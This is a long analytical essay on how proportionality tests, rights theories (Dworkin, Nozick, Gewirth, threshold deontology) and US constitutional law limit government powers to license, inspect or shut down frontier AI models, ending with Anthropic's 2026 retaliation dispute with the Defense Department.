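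In the hospital case, we can assume that the developer's freedom and public safety have equal abstract weight, and that any order would certainly restrict the developer. The attacks would do serious harm (4), but it is only plausible (½) that an order would prevent them, so the denominator is 2. A full suspension is a serious interference (4), and 4 divided by 2 is 2, so the developer's right prevails. Under tiered access, the developer would limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted security professionals and leave the rest of the service unchanged. This is a light interference (1), and 1 divided by 2 is 0.5, so the measure is justified.

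The table extends the example to other levels of evidence, and adds a ten-day suspension on the assumption that it interferes moderately.

| Evidence that the measure will prevent serious harm | Full suspension (4) | Ten-day suspension (2) | Tiered access (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliable (1)** | 1: tie | 0.5: measure stands | 0.25: measure stands |
| **Plausible (½)** | 2: right prevails | 1: tie | 0.5: measure stands |
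| **Not evidently false (¼)** | 4: right prevails | 2: right prevails | 1: tie |

If the evidence weakens from plausible to not evidently false, the case against a full suspension doubles from 2 to 4, and tiered access goes from clearly justified to a tie. Even reliable evidence only brings a full suspension to a tie, because the scale stops at 4.

Ties therefore matter a great deal, and Alexy treats them as a question of how to divide power between constitutional courts and legislatures. A legislature that debates and passes a ban has a good claim to the benefit of the doubt, and a better one than an official who issues an order alone under a statute that Congress wrote for something else.

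The example also assumes that tiered access would prevent all the serious harm. If attackers could pose as security professionals, tiered access might prevent only a moderate amount. The bottom line would then fall to 2 × ½ = 1, and the result would be a tie even with plausible evidence.

### Can freedom and safety share a scale?

Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, argued in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009) that balancing presents moral disagreements as if they were measurements. No unit measures both a company's freedom and a patient's safety, so a judge who weighs one against the other makes a moral choice without defending it. Francisco Urbina argued in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017) that if proportionality means maximising some quantity, it fails because the values have no common measure. If it means open-ended moral reasoning,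 it gives judges little legal guidance, and the people whose rights are at stake cannot predict how judges will rule.

Alexy answers that judges need to compare only how important things are under the constitution, not the things themselves. He relied on a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the payment a serious interference with free expression. It found that the first phrase, one of a series of jokes about people's names, did the officer moderate harm at most, so it did not justify damages. The second was seriously humiliating, and the award for it stood. The judges gave reasons for how serious they considered each interference or harm, and readers can follow and dispute those reasons without a common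 unit of measurement.

This reply shows that judges can rank harms with reasons, but the result depends almost entirely on the grades they assign. Alexy accepted that the numbers only illustrate judgements that people make in words. Competent judges can grade the same facts differently. Barak describes a challenge to an Israeli law that barred the entry of citizens' spouses from the occupied territories. Ten of the eleven judges reached the final balance and split evenly over whether the extra security justified the harm to families. The eleventh thought the law failed the necessity condition.

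The objection applies much less to the rest of the test. Judges can decide whether a suspension serves its stated aim, and whether a filter would work just as well, without measuring freedom and safety on one scale. In the final balance, the formula at least requires an official to grade each element. A company can then dispute the claim that the evidence is "reliable", whereas it would find it harder to dispute an official's bare statement that safety comes first.

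### Speculative catastrophes and precaution

Another objection is that a large enough harm can outweigh any right, however weak the evidence for the harm. This cannot happen on Alexy's three-step scale, where an attack on one hospital and the end of civilisation both score 4. But he also offers a nine-step scale that doubles from 1 to 256. Suppose a possible catastrophe scores 256 and a full suspension, at the lower end of the serious interferences, scores 64. Plausible evidence halves the catastrophe's score to 128, and 64 divided by 128 is 0.5, so the suspension is justified, whereas on the three-step scale the right prevailed by a factor of two. Alexy would also allow a finer scale for reliability, which could reduce the weight of speculative claims again, but the formula does not determine which scales to use.

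Another gap in the formula is that it scores the reliability of an estimate but not the probability of the harm. Suppose careful tests support the estimate that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. The estimate is reliable, so it would score 1. The official must then account for the low odds when grading the harm, and Alexy gives no rule for doing so.

Alexy generally holds that the more serious an interference is, the more certain its factual basis must be. By contrast, under the precautionary principle, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics quotes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Weak evidence that an AI model is dangerous would therefore count against suspending it under Alexy's rule, but would not be a reason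 to wait under the Rio principle.

The Rio version of the precautionary principle is fairly modest, since it rules out one excuse for delay and covers only cost-effective measures. Nuffield prefers the term precautionary "approach", which includes proportionality, along with fairness, transparency, attention to costs and benefits, and a scientific assessment that officials update as evidence arrives. Stronger versions conflict more sharply with proportionality because they require the developer to prove that its model is safe before release, which reverses the burden of proof in *Oakes*.

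The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it knows the model best and profits from it, while other people bear much of the risk. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so a strict burden could amount to a ban. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more broadly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because inaction and regulation both carry risks. For example, suspending a model might stop criminals from using it to attack hospitals, but also stop hospitals from using it to find flaws in their own systems.

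A short suspension partly addresses the concern behind each approach. In the table, a ten-day suspension with plausible evidence is a tie, so a court that gave officials the benefit of the doubt would let it stand. Officials could test the model during those ten days, but would then need reliable evidence to keep it offline longer. If they could renew the order indefinitely on the same evidence, a moderate interference would gradually become a serious one without the justification that requires.

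### Judges and the state's facts

Weighing protects rights better or worse depending on who assesses the facts. In *So What is the Real Legacy of Oakes?*, Choudhry (2006) argued that the Canadian judgment in *Oakes* created a dilemma by demanding firm proof from governments that often have to act without it. He sees the central question as who should bear the risk when the facts are uncertain, and thinks the Canadian court has not answered it consistently.

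Within ten months of *Oakes*, the same chief justice relaxed the test in a case about Sunday shopping. *Oakes* had required a law to limit a right "as little as possible", which he changed to "as little as is reasonably possible". Bredt and Dodek (2001), in *The Increasing Irrelevance of Section 1 of the Charter*, found that the court had also severely weakened its requirements for evidence. Between 1990 and 1999, the court used the test to strike down government action in five of 25 free-expression challenges.

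Judges have particular reason to defer to officials on security, where officials hold secret information and a mistaken ruling could lead to deaths. They can defer even when the legal standard is demanding. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the US Supreme Court said racial restrictions must face "the most rigid scrutiny", but it accepted the military's account of the danger and upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 2011 the Justice Department acknowledged that its lawyers had withheld an intelligence report that undercut that account.

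If an official claims that a model could cause a catastrophe and the judge accepts the claim, the final balance will almost always favour the official. Defenders of proportionality can cite the Israeli fence case, in which the judges accepted that the route served security and still found the harm excessive, but the judges could do so because the route's benefit was limited. The final balance has also rarely been decisive in Canada, where the Supreme Court had by the end of 2024 found only one measure that met every other condition and failed this one, according to Department of Justice Canada.

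Canadian courts defer more to governments on complex policies that balance the interests of competing groups, and less in criminal cases, where the state is the individual's "singular antagonist". An order against an AI company resembles both kinds of case, since the evidence is technical and disputed but the state is acting against a single company.

The Canadian guide also advises departments to gather evidence while they develop a policy, and to keep it in a form they can publish. An official who suspends a model because of classified hacking tests may be unable to follow that advice. The judge must then either examine the tests in private, without the developer's engineers to point out mistakes, or take the official's word for the danger.

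## When should a right hold whatever the benefits of overriding it?

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that certain rights should hold without being weighed against the benefits of overriding them, because a weighing test protects a developer only as well as the judge can check the official's factual claims. They disagree about which rights should have this protection, and about whether preventing a catastrophe would justify overriding them.

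### Rights as trumps

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, distinguished rights from collective goals in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A government pursuing a collective goal may accept losses to one person for larger gains to others. For example, it may subsidise an industry when that makes the country richer and tax it punitively when circumstances change. A right counts in its holder's favour even if honouring it serves no other political aim and hinders others. Free speech is such a right, while increased munitions production is a goal, since no particular manufacturer has a claim to a government contract.

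Dworkin called a political right "a trump over the kind of trade-off argument that normally justifies political action". *Dworkin's Theory of Rights in the Age of Proportionality* (Möller, 2017) gives the example of a government that wants to close a communist newspaper because doing so would reduce strikes, which would help the economy and pay for better hospitals. Even if the government is right about the economy, the owner still has the right to publish.

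Dworkin's claim that rights are trumps is narrower than the metaphor, which suggests that a right beats every opposing reason. In his late work he derived rights from two principles of human dignity: every life matters equally, and each person is responsible for making a success of their own. The state therefore may not restrict people because it thinks their lives are worth less or because it disapproves of their idea of a good life, but it may still make them respect their duties to others. On this view, the state may issue an order that stops criminals from using a model to attack hospitals, because the order enforces such a duty, but it may not close a company whose criticism embarrasses the government, even if the country would be calmer without the criticism.

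Möller would drop Dworkin's word "trumps". If rights trump only the community's welfare, the metaphor leaves out other conflicts, such as those over laws that restrict a person for his own good, and if rights trump everything, it only repeats that policies must comply with rights. He thinks Dworkin's theory fits the proportionality test and gives it the moral foundation it lacks. He is probably right about the word, but the test keeps part of the idea. A judge who finds that an order punishes criticism can reject it for lack of a proper purpose, without reaching the final balancing stage.

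It is less clear whether a company can hold such a right. In 1977 Dworkin counted companies as individuals that may have rights. His later argument fits them badly, because a company has no life of its own to make a success of. The strongest claims against a shutdown may therefore belong to the company's users, staff and researchers, who do have such lives.

### Side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a stricter account in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing rights violations. Suppose a mob will beat five innocent engineers unless the police hand over a sixth. If the police only had to minimize rights violations, they should hand him over, because one beating is better than five. On Nozick's account they may not, and must protect the five in some other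 way.

His reason, according to Essential Scholars (2022), is that people can shape their lives by an overall plan, and that this capacity gives their lives meaning. Using one person as a means to other people's ends disregards that capacity. Critics find it paradoxical to treat violating a right as so bad and yet forbid a violation that would reduce the total number. One answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* is that each person has a duty not to commit the wrong himself, which differs from a duty to reduce the total. That answer fits a government less well than a private person, because protecting people from one another is a large part of a government's job.

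In a 1979 essay (in Nino's *Rights*, 1992), the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart concluded that some liberties are "too precious to be put at the mercy of numbers", although he thought neither Nozick nor Dworkin had found a sound foundation for rights. Someone can accept Hart's conclusion without accepting Nozick's or Dworkin's theory, but they then have to say which liberties they mean.

Nozick held that the state should only protect life, liberty, property and contract, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. Even a state that small could stop a model that people were using to hack into hospitals. A model that only might cause harm is a harder case. Nozick thought the state could forbid some risky activities, such as driving by an epileptic, but should compensate the people it restricts for the disadvantage. Side constraints therefore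 limit the state's power to sacrifice an innocent person more than its power to restrain a dangerous activity.

### A right with no exceptions

Nozick left open whether his constraints would give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". The American philosopher Alan Gewirth took up that question in "Are There Any Absolute Rights?" (1981), another essay in Nino's collection. In Gewirth's terms, someone infringes a right when he fails to carry out the matching duty. He violates the right if he has no justification and overrides it if he has a sufficient one. A right is absolute if nothing could ever justify infringing it.

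Gewirth tested the idea with an extreme case. Terrorists with nuclear weapons threaten to destroy a city unless a man named Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse, but he found the usual defences of refusing inadequate. Abrams could say that he does not intend the deaths in the city, but a factory owner who knowingly poisons a river is responsible for deaths he does not intend. He could say that he only lets people die, but someone who can save a drowning man by throwing him a rope must do so. He could say that he is respecting persons, but the people in the city could ask why he does not respect them.

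Gewirth's own defence was a "principle of the intervening action". The city's residents die only if the terrorists knowingly choose to kill them, so the terrorists bear the responsibility. He reasoned the same way about Martin Luther King, whom critics blamed for riots that followed his marches. Abrams should still do everything else he can, such as negotiating and helping to search for the bombs. He should also remember that people who make such threats may not keep their word.

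Gewirth concluded from this case that every innocent person has a right not to become the intended victim of "a homicidal project" (quoted in Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights*, 2022). That right would forbid a government to kill an innocent researcher for the public good, but it would not forbid a shutdown order, which kills nobody.

His principle also applies poorly to officials who regulate AI. If a model escapes its developer's control and nobody acted deliberately or recklessly, no intervening wrongdoer bears the responsibility. Even when criminals are to blame, an official whose job is to stop them cannot excuse himself by pointing out that they chose to attack. So a developer who wants a fixed limit on shutdown orders needs another argument.

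### Thresholds

Threshold deontology is a compromise in which a right holds even when overriding it would do more good, until the harm at stake becomes very great. Piers Rawling's *Deontology* defines a threshold constraint as a ban on certain kinds of acts "only up to a certain threshold". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an official may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies somewhere between.

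Some threshold deontologists use a single threshold for every right, while others use a sliding scale, on which a graver wrong must prevent a greater harm to be justified. A sliding scale would suit graduated powers over AI, because it could require more evidence of harm for a permanent shutdown than for a ten-day suspension. But it resembles ordinary weighing with extra weight given to the right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two may always give the same answers.

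The most common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, since nothing seems to justify choosing a thousand lives over nine hundred or two thousand. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes the worry of Larry Alexander, an American legal philosopher, that thresholds are foreign to the theory and were added to escape counterexamples. Alexander also pointed out the perverse result that an official one life short of the threshold could reach it by putting one more person in danger. He would then be allowed to kill an innocent person to save everyone, including the person he endangered.

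Legislatures can partly answer the objection that any threshold is arbitrary. A speed limit of 70 is not morally better than one of 69 or 71, but drivers need some number, and a parliament can legitimately choose one from a reasonable range. The perverse incentive to endanger more people in order to cross the threshold is a more serious problem in practice. Suppose officials need a judge's approval to shut down a model unless they expect more than a thousand deaths. An official who expects 950 can cross the line without endangering anyone by raising his estimate, so the exception would be only as reliable as the official the limit was supposed to restrain.

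Uncertainty causes further trouble. Reasonable people disagree about whether a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths should count as 1,000 deaths, the expected loss. Someone may also be unsure whether an act would violate a right at all. One proposal allows the act if the chance of a violation is low enough, but Tarsney observes in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that this cut-off looks arbitrary too. Small risks can also add up. If officials may proceed whenever the chance of punishing a blameless company is below 5%, they may issue 100 orders that each carry an independent 4% chance, which gives them about a 98% chance of punishing at least one blameless company.

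### General rules, announced in advance

Another argument for fixed limits concerns the form of the law and does not depend on ranking rights. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who fails to make law in eight ways. The king decides cases one at a time without general rules, keeps his rules secret, applies them to past conduct, makes them unintelligible, contradicts himself, demands the impossible, changes the rules constantly, and ignores them in practice. Fuller thought a total failure in any of these respects would leave a country without a legal system, though ordinary governments fall short to some degree.

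The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that people can plan their lives only if they can foresee how the state will use force. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run would clearly want to know what could lead officials to block the resulting model. But Hayek also thought that central planners lack the knowledge to direct an economy, and the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to write good rules for a technology that changes every few months.

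Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, an essay on the June export order, accuses the government of four of Fuller's failures, arguing that the order applied to only one company, gave no public reasons, demanded the impossible because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, and contradicted the executive order of ten days earlier. The first two charges are strong. The third is weaker, because Anthropic complied by withdrawing the models from everyone. The fourth overlooks the clause in the executive order that preserved export controls.

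A government can meet Fuller's and Hayek's criteria and still be harsh. For example, a clear public statute banning all frontier training from next year would be general and prospective. The criteria protect a developer from being singled out or surprised, but they don't limit how severely the state may restrict all developers at once.

### Limits on reasons, procedures and time

Fixed limits on AI powers could take several forms, and they differ greatly in what they would cost in an emergency.

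A substantive limit restricts what officials may do or why they may do it. A rule that the state may never punish a company for criticising it limits the reasons officials may act on. They could still shut down a critic's model if they had good evidence that it was dangerous. The philosopher T.M. Scanlon noted that limits on authority often work by restricting the grounds for an action, and that freedom of expression is partly a restriction of this kind.

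Bad motives are hard to prove, but a judge can ask whether the official would have issued the same order against a friendlier company. That comparison is easier when the standard is published and applies to everyone, as Fuller's criteria require.

Other substantive limits rule out a measure whatever the reason for it. For example, the law could forbid officials from making a developer train its model to praise the government. A ban on all state interference with internal research would also be absolute, but much riskier.

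A procedural limit requires officials to take certain steps, such as getting a judge's approval, but doesn't restrict their reasons for acting or the measures they use. It can protect a developer that has no way to prove the officials' motives are bad, because they must present their case to someone who doesn't work for them. Its value depends on how independent that person is and how much of the evidence he sees.

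A time limit makes every order lapse on a set date, which reduces the harm from a mistaken order but does little if officials can renew their own orders. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over the Iran hostage crisis was renewed for the forty-sixth time in November 2025, according to Harmonious Discourse.

### The essence of a right

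The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights combines a fixed limit with a weighing test. Under Article 52(1), any limitation on a Charter right must have a basis in law and "respect the essence of those rights and freedoms". A law that destroys the essence of a right is invalid however great its benefits. A limitation that leaves the essence intact must still be necessary and proportionate, and must either serve a public interest that the EU recognises or protect other people's rights.

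Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show when a law compromises the essence of a right. *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) concerned a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. The Court struck the law down as disproportionate, but found that it left the essence of privacy intact because it did not cover the content of messages. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about transfers of personal data to the United States, the Court held that giving public authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of privacy. It also held that a law compromises the essence of judicial protection if it gives people no legal remedy to see, correct or erase data about themselves.

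An order to withdraw one model would restrict a developer's freedom to do business but probably leave the essence of that freedom intact, because the developer could still sell its other products. A law that barred the developer from challenging the order in court would be far more vulnerable under the essence clause. The clause may therefore protect a developer's access to a judge more firmly than its freedom to sell a particular model.

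Lawyers dispute how fixed the limit is. Some believe each right has a core that judges can identify without weighing anything. Alexy, who devised the weight formula, defines the essence as whatever is left of a right after a proportionate restriction, so on his view the clause adds nothing to the test. The *Schrems* judgment supports the idea of a separate core, because the Court found both breaches without weighing the benefits of surveillance. But the Court rarely finds such a breach, and it has never given a general method for identifying the core, so a developer could not safely predict what it covers.

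### What mistakes cost

An economist would choose between fixed rules and discretion by comparing their costs. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 70, before people act, while courts settle the content of a standard, such as "drive reasonably", when they apply it afterwards. Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers must investigate in advance, but less to apply, so the case for a rule is stronger when the same situation arises often.

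Shutdowns of frontier models are rare and differ from one another, so this argument favours a standard. But the expense of writing and applying the law is probably small compared with the harm from stopping the wrong model or failing to stop the right one.

Suppose officials propose 100 shutdowns, and 5 are warranted. With full discretion, they miss 1 of the 5 and wrongly stop 15 of the other 95. Under a fixed rule that allows a shutdown only if a model has failed a published test and a judge agrees, they miss 2 and wrongly stop 2. If C is the cost of a missed catastrophe and W the cost of a wrongful shutdown, then:

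- discretion costs C + 15W;
- the fixed rule costs 2C + 2W.

Discretion is better only if one missed catastrophe (C) costs more than 13 wrongful shutdowns (13W). If a wrongful shutdown costs $100 million, the break-even cost of a missed catastrophe is $1.3 billion.

So far, all the wrongful shutdowns in the example have been honest mistakes. Suppose instead that 3 of the 15 under discretion are political, and that the fixed rule would have prevented all 3. Each does further damage because other companies see it and stop criticising the government or reporting problems that might embarrass it. If each political shutdown does P in further damage, discretion costs C + 15W + 3P and is better only if C is greater than 13W + 3P. In the table, P is $1 billion.

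| Cost of one missed catastrophe | Discretion, honest mistakes only | Discretion, with 3 political shutdowns | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 billion** | $2.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| **$1.3 billion** | $2.8 billion | $5.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| **$4.3 billion** | $5.8 billion | $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| **$10 billion** | $11.5 billion | $14.5 billion | $20.2 billion |

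Political abuse raises the break-even point from $1.3 billion to $4.3 billion. If each political shutdown did another $10 billion of damage, the break-even point would rise to $31.3 billion. Discretion is still the better choice if the catastrophe is large enough, so these figures will not change the mind of someone who expects AI to threaten millions of lives. That person might change their mind if the fixed rule missed no more catastrophes than discretion did, which depends on how lawmakers write the rule.

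Dworkin and Nozick would object to the whole exercise, because it weighs the harm of a political shutdown against the benefits and allows the shutdown if the benefits are large enough. An objection from the other side is that someone who supports a rule only for its good results seems to have no reason to follow it when breaking it would have better results. Philosophers call following it anyway "rule worship".

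One reply is that all 15 wrongful shutdowns in the example presumably looked justified to the officials who ordered them. If the law let officials break the rule whenever they felt sure, they would prevent the one extra catastrophe but also repeat most of those mistakes. Scanlon similarly distinguished the value of having a right from the harm of violating it once. A man may not mind a particular police search, for example, but would lose a great deal if the police could search him whenever they thought it useful. Scanlon thought that in matters of life and death, the most plausible basis for such rights is mistrust of the people who would make the decisions.

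### When a fixed limit meets a catastrophe

The main objection to fixed limits is that one might someday forbid the only act that would prevent a catastrophe. The standard philosophical example is a hidden nuclear bomb that officials can find only by torturing an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes six replies but calls only two plausible. One is to accept the catastrophe, as Immanuel Kant did when he endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The other is to set a threshold of harm above which the limit gives way.

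Few voters would accept Kant's answer for a rule about software. But in the bomb example the forbidden act is itself the means of rescue, which is not true of most limits that people might place on the state's powers over AI. It is hard to think of a disaster that officials could prevent only by punishing a company for its criticism. If the company's model is dangerous, they can shut it down for that reason. A rule against punishing critics would need careful drafting, since a law that protected everything a critic published could also protect instructions for building a weapon.

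Requiring a judge's approval is dangerous when harm spreads faster than the court can act. Lawmakers can deal with most such cases in advance. Kaplow distinguished how detailed a law is from when lawmakers settle its content, and a fixed rule can include an emergency procedure. For example, the law could let officials halt a model immediately for two days, after which the halt would end unless a judge extended it. Officials could not waive the deadline, however grave they thought the danger.

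In the example of 100 proposed shutdowns, suppose officials use the emergency procedure to halt the same 19 models they would stop with full discretion, 4 rightly and 15 wrongly. The judge upholds the 4 rightful halts and ends 13 of the wrongful ones within two days, at a cost of $5 million each. The other 2 become full wrongful shutdowns at $100 million each. If all the mistakes are honest, the total is C + $265 million, compared with C + $1.5 billion under full discretion and 2C + $200 million under the original fixed rule. The emergency procedure is cheaper than discretion whatever a catastrophe costs, and cheaper than the original rule if a catastrophe costs more than $65 million.

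These figures assume a judge who catches most mistakes. If he often defers to officials and ends only 5 of the 15 wrongful halts, the total cost rises to C + $1.025 billion. That is still less than the cost of full discretion, but the procedure now costs less than the original rule only if a catastrophe costs more than $825 million. If the judge always defers, the procedure is no better than full discretion.

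A judge could also make the opposite mistake and release a model that later causes a disaster. An emergency appeal to a second court would reduce that risk. Letting the official overrule the judge would also prevent some disasters, but the official could then overrule the judge even when the judge was right.

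## Which legal rights could stop a licence, an inspection or a shutdown?

Judges can hold officials only to limits already in the law. American developers can invoke several constitutional rights, but few would defeat a federal law on frontier models that set published standards, gave companies a hearing and let them go to court quickly. The rights matter most when officials act without such a law or for a forbidden reason.

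| Right | Powers it mainly affects | What it demands of officials | Risk to a well-drafted federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free speech** | Licences, bans on publishing, forced reports | Anything from a reasonable link to a legitimate aim up to proof of imminent disaster | Low for a safety licence, high for a ban on publishing research |
| **Freedom from retaliation** | Every power | They may not punish criticism | Very low, though it can defeat a particular order |
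| **Due process** | Licence decisions, suspensions, shutdowns | Notice and a hearing, normally beforehand | Low if the law provides them |
| **Property** | Shutdowns, seizure of weights | Payment, if the measure is a "taking" | Low, because the usual remedy is money |
| **Freedom from unreasonable searches** | Audits, inspections | A warrant, or a chance for the company to object first | Low if the law provides one |
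| **State "right to compute" laws** | State and local rules | Proof that a restriction is necessary | None |

### Code, weights and outputs

In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court panel held that such code is expression because cryptographers read it to exchange ideas. The panel struck down the licensing rules because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The decision does not bind any court today, because the appeals court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did.

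A licence to release a frontier model would resemble the one Bernstein needed, except that people cannot read a model's weights as they read source code. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of rules that would require government approval for frontier models, treats a model's parts differently for this reason. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and the text that people use a model to create, but not the weights. In their view, it gives the model no speech rights of its own. They read *Bernstein* as ruling that object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is not speech. The panel left that question open, so the case supports their view on weights less than they suggest.

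Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. Peter Salib, an American law professor, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is communicating through a model's answers, since its developer neither chooses nor foresees them. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson concluded in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that most outputs are protected, partly because people have a right to receive information. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, took a similar view in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, telling Mounk that AI models are a profound part of how he expresses himself. Courts have barely begun to settle the question. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

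Civil-liberties groups claim more protection for developers than Mark and Scher do. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supported Anthropic against the Defense Department, argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about a model's design and safeguards. The groups' best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on Texas and Florida laws restricting how social media platforms remove and rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed by its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to make public debate more balanced.

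An order to make a chatbot politically neutral would probably fail for the same reason. An order to stop it from helping people hack into hospitals is different, because it does not interfere with the developer's opinions. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether any person has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Developers face a similar problem, since they shape a model's general character but do not choose its individual answers.

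Even if weights are speech, the government may still be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program online. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did. The government could use the same argument to defend shutting down a model because of its hacking ability. *Moody* would also make it harder for a developer to challenge an entire licensing law before anyone enforces it, because the developer would have to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

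### Permission before publication

Courts distrust rules that make people ask permission before they speak. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified a prior restraint.

This objection would apply fully to a law that let officials classify AI research. Mark and Scher think the government would have to convince a court that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government has rarely done so. In 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

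Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of a system for approving models before release, even if models count as speech, provided it has enough procedural safeguards. In the leading case on those safeguards, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that licenses films must decide within a short fixed period, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the law does not protect it. The court must then rule promptly. A frontier licence that met these conditions would be fairly safe, but one that let officials delay a decision indefinitely would be at serious risk if a court decided that releasing weights is speech.

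Mark and Scher add that Congress would have to pass a new statute to create the licence, because courts are reluctant to find such large powers in old ones.

### Forced reports

Reporting duties are easier to defend in court than bans. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose plain facts about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising, but a duty to tell a regulator that someone has stolen a model's weights should survive a legal challenge.

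Duties to express an opinion are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content, because it made companies judge which lawful speech was harmful. A duty to report whether a model spreads harmful ideas would therefore probably fail. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is much closer to an ordinary safety test.

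### Punishing a critic

A developer has the right to criticise the government whether or not its model is speech. Officials may not use any of their powers to punish criticism, however useful the punishment might be. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the clearest example of this fixed limit in the law of frontier AI.

The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, and the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

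On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be labelled a supply chain risk. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

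Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The department wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March in which Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

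The department had relied on two statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that:

- it had engaged in protected speech;
- the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking;
- the speech was a substantial motive for that response.

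Once Anthropic had shown this, the government could win only by proving that it would have done the same thing without the criticism, not just that it could have. The sanctions came the day after Amodei's statement. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

Under this test, the government could not justify its actions by arguing that making an example of Anthropic might make other suppliers more cooperative. National security mattered only as evidence of what officials would have done anyway. American law uses a weighing test when the government acts as an employer or a customer, and the government wanted Lin to apply it. She held that a blacklist covering private business went far beyond a customer's choice of supplier. She also applied the weighing test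 as an alternative, and the government still lost because its ban covered agencies with no role in national security.

Supporters of the government think Lin gave too little weight to military needs. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". But Lin left the department free to replace Claude with another company's model, so it could remove any such veto without blacklisting Claude's developer.

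The protection is also narrower than it seems. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, points out that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something does not automatically punish its speech, although Trump and Hegseth, in their insults, came close to admitting that speech was part of the reason for punishing Anthropic. A company that quietly refuses a contract term may therefore have a weaker claim than one that explains its refusal to the press.

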